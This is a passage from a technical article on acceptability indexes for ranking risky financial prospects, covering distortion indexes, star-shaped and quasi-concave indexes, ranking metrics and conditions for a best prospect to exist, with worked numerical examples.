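- **C:** −240 + 420(3/4)ⁿ = 0, so (3/4)ⁿ = 4/7 and n = 1.95.

B therefore scores 0.72 and C scores 0.95.

*On coherency and other properties of MAXVAR* (2017) gives a short proof that this test satisfies subadditivity. The proof uses losses and the highest draw, but the same argument works for payoffs and the lowest draw. Let (X₁, Y₁), …, (Xₙ, Yₙ) be independent draws from the joint distribution of X and Y. Every sum Xᵢ + Yᵢ is at least the lowest X plus the lowest Y, so the lowest sum is too. Taking expectations shows that the expected minimum of X + Y is at least the sum of the expected minimums of X and Y, so pooling two positions never requires more cash than holding them separately.

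### AIMAX and the combined indexes

AIMAX runs the draws in the other direction. Given a prospect X, it looks for a worse prospect Y such that the best of 1 + x draws from Y has the same distribution as X. X passes at level x if the average of Y is nonnegative. The best of n draws is at most t only if all n of them are, so the distribution function of Y is the n-th root of that of X, and the distortion is

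ψ(y) = y^(1/(1+x)).

At level 1 this is a square root. A has a 25% chance of its worst payoff, so Y has a 50% chance of it. The probabilities of A's four payoffs, from worst to best, become 50%, 20.7%, 15.9% and 13.4%, and the average is −3.7, so A fails. C also fails, with an average of −30, while B passes with an average of 0.25. The break-even levels are 0.90 for A, 1.03 for B and 0.64 for C.

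At level 1, AIMIN's second draw raises the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster to about two in a million, whereas AIMAX's square root raises it to one in a thousand.

The other two indexes apply both kinds of stress, each in a different order:

- **AIMINMAX** finds a prospect Z such that the best of 1 + x draws from Z is distributed like X, and then takes the lowest of 1 + x draws from Z. Its distortion is ψ(y) = 1 − (1 − y^(1/(1+x)))^(1+x).
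- **AIMAXMIN** takes the lowest of 1 + x draws from X, and then finds a prospect Y such that the best of 1 + x draws from Y is distributed like that minimum. Its distortion is ψ(y) = (1 − (1 − y)^(1+x))^(1/(1+x)).

*Time consistency of dynamic risk measures and dynamic performance measures generated by distortion functions* (Bielecki, Cialenco and Liu, 2023) proves the draws interpretation for the distortions behind AIMIN and AIMAX at whole-number levels, and states it for the two combined distortions.

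The combined indexes give lower numbers because they stress a prospect twice. On AIMINMAX, A scores 0.37, B 0.34 and C 0.31. On AIMAXMIN, the scores are 0.42, 0.38 and 0.34. Eberlein and Madan calculate an AIMINMAX of 0.26 for a stock with a 15% mean return and 35% volatility when the interest rate is zero. Adding options and other nonlinear securities to the position raises it only to 0.30.

Cherny and Filipović discuss one more distortion, the Wang transform

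ψ(y) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(y) + x),

where Φ is the distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For a normally distributed payoff, a stress of x simply lowers the mean by x standard deviations. The payoff therefore breaks even when x equals its mean divided by its standard deviation, and the index is the Sharpe ratio. For other payoffs the two can differ. A, B and C score 0.58, 0.54 and 0.49 on the Wang transform.

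### Why the rankings differ

| Index | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES index | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.71 | C, A, B |
| GLR | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.25 | A, B, C |
| RAROC (worst loss) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.31 | B, A, C |
| AIMIN | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.95 | A, C, B |
| AIMAX | 0.90 | 1.03 | 0.64 | B, A, C |
| AIMINMAX | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.31 | A, B, C |
| AIMAXMIN | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.34 | A, B, C |
| Wang transform | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.49 | A, B, C |

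Only comparisons within a row mean anything, because each index has its own scale.

Since size does not affect any of these scores, we can rescale the prospects so that each has a worst loss of 100. The trade-offs are then easier to see:

| Prospect | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −100 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 50 |
| B × 5 | −100 | −100 | 200 | 300 | 75 |
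| C ÷ 2.4 | −100 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 31.25 |

The rescaled C pays 25 more than A in state 2, 25 less in state 3 and 75 less in state 4, so their ranking depends on how much weight the stress leaves on the better states. At A's break-even level on the ES index, the weights on states 2, 3 and 4 are 40%, 20% and 0%. Relative to A, C gains 10 from state 2 and loses 5 from state 3, and its shortfall in state 4 has no effect, so C ranks higher. At A's break-even level on AIMIN, the weights are 31.25%, 18.75% and 6.25%. C gains 7.8 from state 2 and loses 9.4 from states 3 and 4, so A ranks higher. GLR and RAROC weight the three states equally, which makes A's lead larger.

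**A against B.** The rescaled B pays 150 less than A in state 2, 100 more in state 3 and 150 more in state 4. RAROC puts all the extra weight on the worst state and treats the other three alike, so B's total advantage of 250 outweighs its disadvantage of 150. AIMAX moves weight mainly, but not entirely, to the worst outcome, which hurts B little because its two worst outcomes are equal. The other indexes also move weight to state 2, where B loses and A gains. GLR does so because state 2 is a loss for B, and the ES index and AIMIN do so because it is the second-worst outcome.

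**B against C.** C loses a quarter of the time and B half the time, but C's loss is much larger relative to its gains. C ranks above B only on the ES index and AIMIN, which limit how far the probability of the worst outcome can rise. The limits for all the indexes are as follows, for outcomes so rare that their own probability hardly affects the rest:

| Index at level x | Most it can multiply the probability of a rare disaster by | What it multiplies the probability of a rare windfall by |
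|---|---|---|
| ES index | 1 + x | 0 |
| AIMIN | 1 + x | 0 |
| GLR | at most 1 + x | 1 / (1 + x P(X < 0)) |
| RAROC (worst loss) | no limit | 1 / (1 + x) |
| AIMAX | no limit | 1 / (1 + x) |
| AIMINMAX, AIMAXMIN, Wang transform | no limit | 0 |

GLR also has a limit, and Eberlein and Madan criticise both it and AIMIN for this. GLR is the only index in the table whose stress depends on whether a payoff is a loss rather than on its rank. It is therefore not a distortion index, as Cherny and Filipović note. A distortion index applies the same curve to every prospect, whereas GLR's extra weight stops at each prospect's own probability of a loss.

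Some evidence suggests that the limit matters for real investments. Cherny and Filipović describe a test in which Eberlein and Madan scored hedge funds on the four indexes of Cherny and Madan. The results from AIMAX, AIMINMAX and AIMAXMIN were highly correlated with one another, but AIMIN's had relatively little correlation with theirs. Cherny and Filipović take this to suggest that indexes without a limit are superior. The test supports the weaker conclusion that the limit changes the ranking, since three indexes that share a feature could give similar results and still be wrong. In the small example, C also comes last on all three indexes without a limit but second on AIMIN.

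The indexes also lead to different portfolios. Kováčová and colleagues maximised the ES index, GLR and RAROC over mixtures of two assets, one of which had a smaller worst loss and a lower average return. All three optimal portfolios had more than half the money in that asset. The ES index gave the most balanced portfolio, and RAROC, which has only the worst state in its denominator, gave the least balanced.

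### Matching the index to the decision

**A ruinous worst case.** Someone who fears a rare disaster needs an index that can raise its probability a lot. Compare a coin flip that wins 2 or loses 1 with a bet that wins 1 with probability 99% and otherwise loses 49.5. Their averages are almost equal, at 0.5 and 0.495, and they tie exactly on GLR:

| Index | Coin flip | Rare disaster |
|---|---|---|
| GLR | 1.00 | 1.00 |
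| ES index | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| AIMIN | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| AIMAX | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| AIMINMAX | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| RAROC (worst loss) | 0.50 | 0.01 |

The rare-disaster bet scores far higher on the ES index and AIMIN because it nearly always wins. The coin flip scores higher on AIMAX, AIMINMAX and RAROC, so these three suit someone who cannot survive the large loss. Their drawback, which Cherny and Filipović point out for distortion indexes without a limit, is that the score may depend heavily on the extreme tail, and estimates of the tail change with the data and the model. RAROC against the worst loss has this problem most severely, since it depends on which worst case the analyst included.

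These indexes are all scale invariant, so their scores don't reflect whether a loss is too large for the chooser to bear. If losing 240 would mean bankruptcy, the chooser has to exclude C at that size before comparing scores, or take a smaller share of it.

Some people mind how often they lose, even when the losses are small, such as a fund manager whose clients leave after a losing quarter. The ES index reflects this concern most directly, because the probability of a loss sets a ceiling on the score. AIMIN also penalises frequent losses. The VaR index suits someone who cares only about the frequency of losses, not their size, but it does not reward diversification. If the chooser can afford the losses and will face many similar, independent decisions, their total matters more than their frequency. GLR then fits better, since it compares the average outcome with the mean loss, however the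 losses are spread.

An investor in start-ups may accept many failures for the sake of one large success. If A's best payoff rises from 150 to 550, its average rises from 50 to 150. The ES index stays at 0.60, while AIMIN rises from 1.00 to 1.42 and AIMAX from 0.90 to 2.24. GLR and RAROC both triple, to 6 and 1.50. A gain much rarer than one in four would raise AIMIN less, because AIMIN's weight on the gain shrinks towards zero. GLR, RAROC and AIMAX keep some weight on every gain, so they suit this investor better. But GLR can reward rare gains too much. Rossello explains that in some standard market models, trades with very rare gains push it up without limit.

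When both a ruinous loss and a large gain matter, AIMAX is a reasonable compromise, since it raises the weight of the worst outcomes without limit and never reduces the weight of the best ones to zero. AIMINMAX gives large gains less weight. The chooser should settle on an index before calculating the scores, because each of A, B and C ranks first on at least one standard index, and someone who picks the index afterwards can justify any of them.

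## Deciding whether size and diversification should count

Anyone who uses a coherent index has already settled two questions. The size of a position is irrelevant, and a blend never scores below both of its parts. Both answers are open to dispute, and later authors have relaxed one or the other. Their indexes still come from risk tests that grow stricter with the level, but the tests are of a different kind:

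| Index | Shrinking a position | Blending two prospects | Risk measures behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent | No effect | Never scores below the lower of the two | Coherent |
| Quasi-concave | Never lowers the score, may raise it | Never scores below the lower of the two | Convex |
| Star-shaped | Never lowers the score, may raise it | Can score below both | Star-shaped |
| Ranking metric | Can raise or lower the score | Safe if one of the two is a sure amount | Monotone, with a weak condition on mixing with cash |

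### Why size might matter

The argument for scale invariance is that it separates what to hold from how much to hold. According to *Dynamic quasi-concave performance measures*, scale invariance may suit only a large investor for whom quantity does not matter, and only when liquidity risk is negligible. Liquidity risk is the danger that the holder of a large position cannot sell it without moving the price.

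The coherent theory can handle part of this concern, because a coherent index penalises size if the analyst knows the cost of trading and subtracts it from the payoffs. Scale invariance gives A and 4A the same score, but four lots of A need not pay 4A. Suppose that selling λ lots moves the price against the seller and costs 5λ² in total. One lot then pays (−105, 45, 95, 145) and scores 0.52 on the ES index, compared with 0.60 without the cost. Four lots pay (−480, 120, 320, 520) and score 0.28.

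This remedy is not available when the price has to come from the index itself. In *conic finance*, a pricing method that Cherny and Madan introduced, a dealer sells a payoff D for the smallest price a at which the dealer's position, a − D, reaches a fixed level γ on the index. That price is ρ_γ(−D). Suppose D pays 100 in state 1 and nothing otherwise, for an average of 25. On the ES index at level 1, the dealer asks 50 for one contract and 500 for ten. Bielecki, Cialenco and Chen (2014), in *Dynamic Conic Finance via Backward Stochastic Difference Equations*, object that buyers of more shares typically pay a higher price per share. They credit Rosazza Gianin and Sgarra with observing that a weaker axiom, which allows a larger position to score lower, captures this.

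### Quasi-concave indexes and convex risk measures

A *quasi-concave index*, as Righi defines it, is monotone and quasi-concave and has the Fatou property. It scores every sure loss at 0 and the zero prospect, which is the same as doing nothing, at infinity. It need not be scale invariant. Rosazza Gianin and Sgarra showed in 2013 that such indexes correspond to increasing families of *convex* risk measures. A convex risk measure is monotone and translation invariant, like a coherent one, but the other two properties give way to a single condition:

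ρ(λX + (1 − λ)Y) ≤ λρ(X) + (1 − λ)ρ(Y) for λ between 0 and 1.

The risk measure ρ_x(X) is still the least cash that raises the score of X to x. If X + m and Y + n both score at least x, then by quasi-concavity so does λ(X + m) + (1 − λ)(Y + n). The blend λX + (1 − λ)Y therefore needs at most λm + (1 − λ)n in cash, which gives convexity. The main difference from the coherent case is the next step, where scale invariance turned the equal blend into the sum X + Y. Without that axiom, the proof bounds the cash only for blends.

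Scenarios make the difference easier to see. A coherent risk measure either admits a scenario or ignores it. A convex risk measure with the Fatou property admits every scenario Q but subtracts a penalty f(Q), which is larger for less plausible ones:

ρ(X) = the largest value of E_Q[−X] − f(Q) over all Q.

Doubling a position doubles its expected loss under every scenario but leaves the penalties unchanged. Scenarios too implausible to affect the risk of a small position can therefore determine the risk of a large one.

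#### An index that responds to size

Righi describes an index built from utility functions u_x that become more risk averse as x rises. The score of X is the highest x at which E[u_x(X)] still reaches a fixed threshold. Take u_x(y) = 1 − exp(−xy/100) and a threshold of 0, so that X passes at level x when the average of exp(−xX/100) is at most 1. The break-even level for A solves

eˣ + e^(−0.5x) + e^(−x) + e^(−1.5x) = 4,

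which gives x = 1.05. At this level the worst scenario puts a probability of 71% on state 1. A's expected loss there is 47, and the penalty is also 47, so A just passes. Two lots of A have an expected loss of 94 under that scenario against the same penalty, so 2A fails. In general, λX scores 1/λ times as much as X, and 2A scores 0.52.

With such an index the ranking depends on the sizes on offer:

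| Prospect | As given | Scaled to a worst loss of 100 | Scaled to an average gain of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| B | 2.77 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| C | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| Order | B, A, C | A, C, B | A, B, C |

With each prospect at its stated size, B ranks first because it is small. If the chooser can only take or leave the prospects at those sizes, the first column is the relevant one. But if the chooser can also vary the size, a smaller position always scores higher. A tenth of B scores 27.7, and the score grows without limit as the position shrinks. The chooser then needs a constraint from outside the index, such as the minimum average gain in the last column.

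The infinite score for doing nothing has the same effect. Hitaj and colleagues associate it with passive investors, who treat their current holdings as the best available baseline. The infinite score is not limited to quasi-concave indexes, since it also follows from Cherny and Madan's axioms if scores have no upper limit. The sure gains 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on then all score infinity, and because they converge to 0, the Fatou property gives 0 an infinite score.

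*Dynamic quasi-concave performance measures* calls this a puzzle, because the same index can give every sure loss, however small, a score of 0. It resolves the puzzle by replacing the Fatou property with continuity from below, which requires that if prospects rise towards X, their scores converge to the score of X. An index that scores sure losses at 0 then scores doing nothing at 0 too. Neither convention helps someone decide whether to take any prospect at all, because no prospect can beat doing nothing under the Fatou property, and every prospect with a positive score beats it under continuity from below.

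### Star-shaped indexes

Righi keeps only the requirement that shrinking a position never lowers its score. An index is *star-shaped* if α(0) = ∞ and

α(λX) ≥ α(X) for λ between 0 and 1.

In Righi's definition, such an index must also be monotone, have the Fatou property and score sure losses at 0.

When α(0) = ∞, either of the stronger axioms implies star-shapedness. Under quasi-concavity, λX is a blend of X with the zero prospect, so

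α(λX) = α(λX + (1 − λ)0) ≥ min{α(X), α(0)} = α(X).

Scale invariance implies star-shapedness, because α(λX) equals α(X) for every λ > 0 and the score at λ = 0 is infinite by assumption. The converse holds only with an extra condition, that the sum X + Y always scores at least as high as the lower-scoring of X and Y. Suppose that a star-shaped index meets this condition. A blend is the sum of two shrunken prospects, neither of which scores below its original, so the index is quasi-concave. Doubling has no effect, because 2X = X + X scores at least as high as X by the condition and no higher by star-shapedness. The same argument for other multiples gives scale invariance.

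Castagnoli, Cattelan and colleagues (2021), in *Star-shaped Risk Measures*, find a similar collapse in the original theory of coherent risk. To justify positive homogeneity, Artzner and colleagues argued that ρ(λX) should be at least λρ(X) for λ > 1, because a very large position carries additional liquidity risk. That inequality is star-shapedness for risk measures. Subadditivity implies the opposite inequality for whole-number λ, so together they force equality and the extra charge for liquidity disappears. Castagnoli and colleagues suggest this may be unintended.

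#### When blending can hurt

A blend merges two positions and scales each of them down. Quasi-concavity requires that the benefit of scaling down always outweighs any harm from merging. Star-shapedness covers only the scaling, which is why Castagnoli and colleagues say that it takes no stance on "merge-and-downsize" strategies. Righi adds that there is no empirical support for the claim that mergers are generally feasible.

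Disagreement among experts gives a concrete case. Expert 1 thinks that state 1 has a probability of only 1% and that the other three states have 33% each. Expert 2 holds the same view with state 2 as the unlikely one. Both use the gain-loss ratio. The prospects are C = (−240, 180, 180, 180) and C′ = (180, −240, 180, 180), and half of each pays (−30, −30, 180, 180):

| Score | C | C′ | Half of each |
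|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 73.3 | 0.5 | 10.6 |
| Expert 2 | 0.5 | 73.3 | 10.6 |
| Lower of the two | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10.6 |
| Average of the two | 36.9 | 36.9 | 10.6 |
| Higher of the two | 73.3 | 73.3 | 10.6 |

Using the lower score rewards the blend, and the lower of two quasi-concave indexes is always quasi-concave. Using the higher score penalises the blend, but Righi notes that an institution may do this because it delegates the decision to the business line that rates the prospect best, while covering only a limited part of its losses. Medians of several experts' scores are also star-shaped but typically not quasi-concave, and they are less sensitive to one extreme opinion.

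Righi also states that a weighted average of quasi-concave indexes is quasi-concave. The table is a counterexample, since the average falls from 36.9 to 10.6. Averaging the risk measures instead does preserve diversification, because a weighted average of convex risk measures is convex. An analyst who wants to combine opinions without penalising blends can therefore average the experts' cash requirements at each level and build a single index from the result.

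The same numbers can describe one person who can take a precaution. Castagnoli and colleagues consider a decision maker whose actions change how plausible the scenarios are. Suppose one precaution makes state 1 unlikely, another makes state 2 unlikely, and the person can take only one. Someone holding C guards against state 1, and someone holding C′ guards against state 2. Someone holding the blend can guard against only one state and remains exposed to the other. The relevant score is the higher of the scores under the two precautions, and blending lowers it.

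Derivatives dealers face a similar problem. They must post margin with a clearing house, an intermediary that guarantees trades, and often have several to choose from. If a dealer can use only one for a given deal, the effective charge is the lowest on offer. Castagnoli and colleagues point out that this lowest charge is star-shaped but need not be convex, even if every clearing house uses a convex risk measure.

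### The representation theorem for star-shaped indexes

Righi proves that three descriptions of an index α are equivalent:

- α is a star-shaped acceptability index.
- There are star-shaped acceptance sets 𝒜_x that shrink as x rises and contain the limits of their bounded convergent sequences, and α(X) = sup{x > 0 : X ∈ 𝒜_x}.
- There are star-shaped risk measures ρ_x that increase with x and have the Fatou property, and α(X) = sup{x > 0 : ρ_x(X) ≤ 0}.

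A set of prospects is star-shaped if, for each member X, it contains the line segment from X to 0, meaning every λX with λ between 0 and 1. A risk measure is star-shaped if ρ(λX) ≥ λρ(X) for λ ≥ 1, so the cash needed per unit never falls as the position grows.

Most of the proof is the same as for coherent indexes, with star-shapedness carried from one description to the next. If X is in 𝒜_x, the set of prospects that score at least x, and 0 < λ < 1, then α(λX) ≥ α(X) ≥ x, so λX is also in 𝒜_x. In the other direction, if λX passes the test at x for some λ > 1, then ρ_x(X) ≤ ρ_x(λX)/λ ≤ 0, so X passes too. The theorem includes the earlier ones as special cases. The index is scale invariant exactly when the acceptance sets are cones, and quasi-concave exactly when they are convex.

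#### Star-shaped indexes as maxima

Righi also shows that every star-shaped index is the maximum of a family of quasi-concave ones. A simplified version of the construction explains why. Take a star-shaped index α and any prospect Y, and define an index β_Y that scores a prospect Z as follows:

- infinity if Z never loses;
- otherwise α(Y), if Z pays at least as much as λY in every state for some λ between 0 and 1;
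- otherwise 0.

The index β_Y never scores a prospect higher than α does. If Z pays at least as much as λY, then α(Z) ≥ α(λY) ≥ α(Y) by monotonicity and star-shapedness. β_Y is also quasi-concave, because if two prospects pay at least as much as λY and λ′Y, any blend of them pays at least as much as the same blend of λY and λ′Y, which is again a shrunken Y. Since β_Y gives Y the score α(Y), the highest score these indexes give a prospect is exactly its score under α.

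The abstract of Righi's paper describes this representation as a minimum, but the theorem gives a maximum. It can't be a minimum in general, because a minimum of quasi-concave indexes is quasi-concave. The error may come from the corresponding theorem by Castagnoli and colleagues, which shows that a star-shaped risk measure is the minimum of the convex risk measures above it. A lower risk measure gives a higher index, so the minimum becomes a maximum for indexes.

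The converse is not quite true, because the maximum of infinitely many quasi-concave indexes can lose the Fatou property. Suppose there are two states, and let Y_n = (−1, 1 + 1/n). Let β_n score infinity for prospects that never lose, 1 for any other prospect that pays at least as much in both states as Y_n or a scaled-down copy of it, and 0 otherwise. The maximum of these indexes gives 1 to every Y_n, but it gives 0 to their limit, (−1, 1), which pays less than Y_n in the second state and loses more than any scaled-down copy in the first. Righi notes that the converse does hold for monotone indexes if one drops the Fatou property, but that property helps to guarantee that a best prospect exists.

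### The VaR index

The best-known star-shaped index that is not quasi-concave is the VaR index, which depends only on the probability of a loss:

α(X) = 1/P(X < 0) − 1.

A and C′ each lose in one state out of four and score 3. A portfolio with 70% in A and 30% in C′ pays (−16, −37, 124, 159), so it loses in two states and scores 1. Other indexes rate the same blend differently:

| Index | A | C′ | 70% A, 30% C′ |
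|---|---|---|---|
| VaR index | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| ES index | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| GLR | 2.00 | 1.25 | 4.34 |
| RAROC (worst loss) | 0.50 | 0.31 | 1.55 |

Many people would call the VaR score a defect. The blend has a higher average than A and a worst loss of 37, against 100 for A and 240 for C′. An investor who holds the blend can triple the score by selling the C′ part, which raises the worst loss from 37 to 70. Because the index ignores the size of losses, it can lead an investor to choose concentrated positions with rare and enormous losses.

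The other reading is that the index is correct, because merging the two positions doubled the probability of a loss. The index penalizes merging only when A makes up between about 64% and 83% of the portfolio, where neither position earns enough to cover the other's loss. With 60% in A, the portfolio pays (12, −66, 132, 162) and scores 3. Someone who faces the same penalty for any loss, such as a borrower who breaches a loan agreement by reporting one, could reasonably prefer a 25% chance of losing 66 to a 50% chance of losing 16 or 37. For that person quasi-concavity is the wrong axiom, and the VaR index is suitable only if some other rule limits the size of the losses.

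An index can also include such bounds. Righi builds one from the *benchmark loss VaR*, which sets a maximum probability for each size of loss. Suppose that, at level x, the probability of losing more than t must not exceed 100/((1 + x)(100 + t)) for any t ≥ 0, so larger losses must be rarer. A scores 1 on this index, half of A scores 1.67 and twice A scores 0.33. The prospect (50, −100, 100, 150) has the same distribution as A, so it also scores 1, but an equal blend of the two pays (−25, −25, 100, 150) and scores only 0.6. The index is star-shaped, but it is not scale invariant, because the score changes with size, and it is not quasi-concave, because a blend can score below both of its parts.

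### Ranking metrics

Hitaj and colleagues weaken the axioms further. Their *ranking metric* is a function r that is monotone and satisfies *cash-quasiconcavity*: for every prospect X and sure amount k,

r(λX + (1 − λ)k) ≥ min{r(X), r(k)} for λ between 0 and 1.

A blend of a prospect with cash must score at least as much as the lower-scoring of the two, but a blend of two risky prospects can have any score. For example, let r(X) be the 40% quantile of X, or 0 if the quantile is negative. C and C′ both score 180, but an equal blend of them scores 0 because it loses 30 half the time. An equal blend of C and a sure 100 pays (−70, 140, 140, 140) and scores 140, which is more than the 100 that the sure amount scores alone.

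Hitaj and colleagues prove that the axiom has an equivalent in terms of preferences. Suppose that r is finite, monotone and continuous, and falls to 0 as the holder removes more and more cash from any prospect. Then r is cash-quasiconcave exactly when anyone who ranks prospects by r and is indifferent between a prospect X and a sure amount k finds every mixture of the two at least as good as X.

One direction is immediate, since a mixture scores at least as high as its lower-scoring component, and here the two scores are equal. For the other, suppose X scores higher than k. By continuity, we can remove cash from X until the remainder scores the same as k. By assumption, a mixture of the remainder with k scores at least r(k). The same mixture of X with k pays more, so it scores at least as high. If k scores higher than X, the same argument works with cash removed from k.

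Continuity is a strong requirement here. The ES index gives a sure amount a score of infinity if it is zero or positive and 0 if it is negative, so no sure amount has the same score as A. The ES index is quasi-concave and therefore cash-quasiconcave, but the result about indifference does not apply to it.

Hitaj and colleagues also prove that ranking metrics are exactly the functions of the form sup{x > 0 : ρ_x(X) ≤ 0}, where the ρ_x are risk measures that increase with x. Here a risk measure need only be monotone and never assign a mixture of a prospect and cash more risk than the riskier of the two. Its value need not be an amount of cash. For any ranking metric r, the family ρ_x(X) = x − r(X) works, but it only restates the score, so the theorem is less informative about the index than Cherny and Madan's.

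#### Telling sure gains apart

The advantage of giving up so much structure is that a ranking metric can tell good prospects apart where a coherent index ties them at infinity. Take a single risk measure ρ and let the level add a fixed charge, ρ_x(X) = ρ(X) + x. The result is

r(X) = max{0, −ρ(X)},

the cash that the holder could withdraw while the prospect stays acceptable. If ρ is the ES at 75%, a sure gain of 10 scores 10 and a sure gain of 20 scores 20. The prospects (1, 2) and (1, 5), with equally likely states, score 1.33 and 2.33. A scores 16.7, B scores 0 and C scores 40.

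Unlike a star-shaped index, this metric gives twice A a score of 33.3 and half of A a score of 8.3, so the chooser would always want a larger position. Ranking metrics allow this because doing nothing (the prospect 0) need not score infinity. If 0 does score infinity, blending X with 0 can never lower its score, so the metric has to be star-shaped.

Some ranking metrics give their highest score to a position of intermediate size. Hitaj and colleagues include the *certainty equivalent*, the sure amount that a person with utility u values as highly as the prospect, with negative values set to 0. A sure gain of k scores k here too. With the utility function u(y) = 1 − exp(−y/100), A scores 2.1, half of A scores 13.2 and twice A scores 0. The score is highest at about 52% of A. A chooser can therefore use the metric to pick the size as well as the prospect, but has to fix the degree of risk aversion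 in advance.

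## Checking that a best prospect exists

There is always a best prospect among A, B and C, because any three scores have a maximum. But most feasible sets are infinite, since they contain every blend of some assets or every prospect that some trading strategy can produce. In an infinite set, the scores can approach a limit that no prospect reaches, and then no prospect has the highest score.

### When a maximum exists

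Prospects X₁, X₂, … converge *in probability* to X if, for any ε > 0, the probability that Xₙ and X differ by more than ε falls to zero as n grows. A set of prospects is *compact* in this sense if every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a member of the set. If a feasible set is compact, its members share a common bound, and the index α has the Fatou property, then the set contains a prospect with the highest score.

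To prove it, let s be the supremum of the scores and choose feasible prospects whose scores rise to s. By compactness, a subsequence converges to some feasible X. For any level x below s, all but finitely many prospects in the subsequence score at least x, so by the Fatou property X does too. Since this holds for every x below s, X scores s.

Kováčová and colleagues use this argument to show that, for coherent indexes, the output of their bisection method approaches a best prospect. They need scale invariance only because they state the Fatou property for prospects bounded by 1. If the property is stated for prospects with any common bound, the proof uses neither scale invariance nor quasi-concavity, so it also holds for star-shaped indexes such as the VaR index.

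The theorem covers the blends of finitely many bounded assets without short sales. The weights are nonnegative and sum to one, so they form a closed and bounded set, and the payoffs vary continuously with them. A and C′ therefore have a best blend on every index with the Fatou property. With a share w in A, the blend pays

(180 − 280w, −240 + 290w, 180 − 80w, 180 − 30w).

The gain-loss ratio is highest, at 4.4, when w = 9/14, or about 64%. The blend then pays (0, −53.6, 128.6, 160.7). Below that share, adding more of A reduces the loss in state 2 without causing a loss in state 1. Above it, the loss in state 1 grows almost as fast as the loss in state 2 shrinks, and the average gain falls.

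All three conditions are necessary. Without the Fatou property, for example, there may be no best prospect. The index E[X]⁺ / P(X ≤ 0), which counts a payoff of exactly zero as a loss, lacks this property. If the available prospects pay (−1, t, 3 − 2t) in three equally likely states, with t from 0 to 1, the score is 2 − t when t is positive but only 1 when t is zero. The scores therefore approach 2 as t falls towards zero but never reach it.

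The common bound also needs checking, because Kováčová and colleagues derive it from compactness, a step that is valid with finitely many states but not in general. Let X pay 1 or −1 with equal probability, so that its GLR is 0. For n ≥ 2, let Xₙ be X plus a bonus of 2ⁿ(1 − 1/n), paid on an event of probability 2⁻ⁿ within the half where X gains. The bonus becomes less likely as n grows, so Xₙ converges to X in probability, and the Xₙ together with X form a compact set. But Xₙ has an average of 1 − 1/n and a mean loss of 1/2, so it scores 2 − 2/n, and the scores again approach 2 without reaching it.

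Compactness itself fails when positions can grow without limit. Suppose someone must keep C but can add any amount λ of A. The GLR of C + λA is

(75 + 50λ) / (60 + 25λ),

which is 1.25 for C alone, 1.47 at λ = 1, 1.85 at λ = 10 and 1.98 at λ = 100. The limit is 2, the score of A by itself, and the holder of C can never quite get there.

### What quasi-concavity adds

If the feasible set contains every blend of its members and the index is quasi-concave, any blend of two best prospects is also a best prospect, so the optimal set has no gaps. But the VaR index can produce gaps. For example, its best blends of A and C′ form two intervals, one on each side of the range in which it penalises merging them.

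Quasi-concavity also makes existence easier to prove when there are infinitely many states, because compactness in probability is then a demanding condition. For example, suppose Xₙ pays 1 or −1 according to the nth of infinitely many fair coin tosses. These prospects are bounded, but any two differ by 2 with probability 1/2, so no subsequence converges in probability.

In a weaker kind of convergence, called *weak-star*, Xₙ converges to X if E[ZXₙ] approaches E[ZX] for every random variable Z with a finite mean absolute value. The coin tosses converge weak-star to 0 because their positive and negative values cancel in the limit when weighted by any fixed Z. By a standard theorem of functional analysis, every bounded set that is closed under this convergence is also compact under it.

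Quasi-concave indexes suit this setting because their level sets {α ≥ x} are weak-star closed. A prospect X belongs to a level set when it passes that level's convex test, which requires E_Q[X] + f(Q) ≥ 0 for every scenario Q, where f is the penalty. Since E_Q[X] = E[ZX], where Z is the factor by which Q multiplies the original probabilities, each inequality still holds in a weak-star limit, so the limit also passes the test.

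A maximum then exists on any feasible set that is weak-star compact. For each x below the supremum s, the feasible prospects that score at least x form a nonempty closed set, and these sets shrink as x rises. Because the feasible set is compact, these nested sets have a common member, which scores s.

The link with scenarios extends beyond indexes. Källblad (2018), in *Risk- and ambiguity-averse portfolio optimization with quasiconcave utility functionals*, recalls a theorem that a monotone, quasi-concave criterion on bounded prospects has weak-star closed level sets exactly when its value for each prospect X is the lowest value, over scenarios Q, of a suitable function of Q and E_Q[X].

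#### A star-shaped index with no maximum

Under a star-shaped index, too, a weak-star compact set may have no best prospect. For n = 1, 2, …, let the Xₙ be independent prospects that pay −1 with probability 1/2 + 1/(n + 2) and 0.5 otherwise. Their means approach −0.25, and they converge weak-star to a sure loss of 0.25. Together with that sure loss, they form a weak-star compact set.

The VaR index depends only on the probability of a loss. That probability is 5/6 for X₁, 60% for X₈ and 51% for X₉₈, which gives scores of 0.20, 0.67 and 0.96. The scores approach 1 but never reach it, and the limit prospect, which always loses, scores 0.

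Adding all the blends makes the set convex, but the index still has no maximum on it. A blend avoids a loss only when at most a third of its weight is in losing prospects, counting half of any weight in the sure loss. If each Xₙ lost exactly half of the time, the losing weight would be equally likely to be at least two-thirds or at most one-third, so a blend could avoid a loss at most half of the time. Each Xₙ loses more than half of the time, so every blend scores below 1. A quasi-concave index with the Fatou property always has a maximum on this set.

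### Righi's optimality condition

A star-shaped index is the maximum of a family of quasi-concave indexes αᵢ, and Righi uses this to characterise the best prospect. A feasible prospect X* is best exactly when, for some i*, the pair (X*, i*) maximises αᵢ(X) over all feasible X and all i.

To prove this, suppose first that X* is best, and choose i* so that αᵢ*(X*) = α(X*). For any other pair (X, i), αᵢ(X) ≤ α(X) ≤ α(X*) = αᵢ*(X*), so (X*, i*) is a joint maximum. Conversely, suppose (X*, i*) is a joint maximum. Every feasible X has some i with α(X) = αᵢ(X), so α(X) ≤ αᵢ*(X*) ≤ α(X*), and X* is best.

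The VaR index shows what the condition can do. For any event N, define an index that gives a prospect

- infinity if it never loses;
- otherwise 1/P(N) − 1, if it loses only within N;
- otherwise 0.

Each of these indexes is quasi-concave, and their maximum is the VaR index, because the smallest N that works is the event of a loss.

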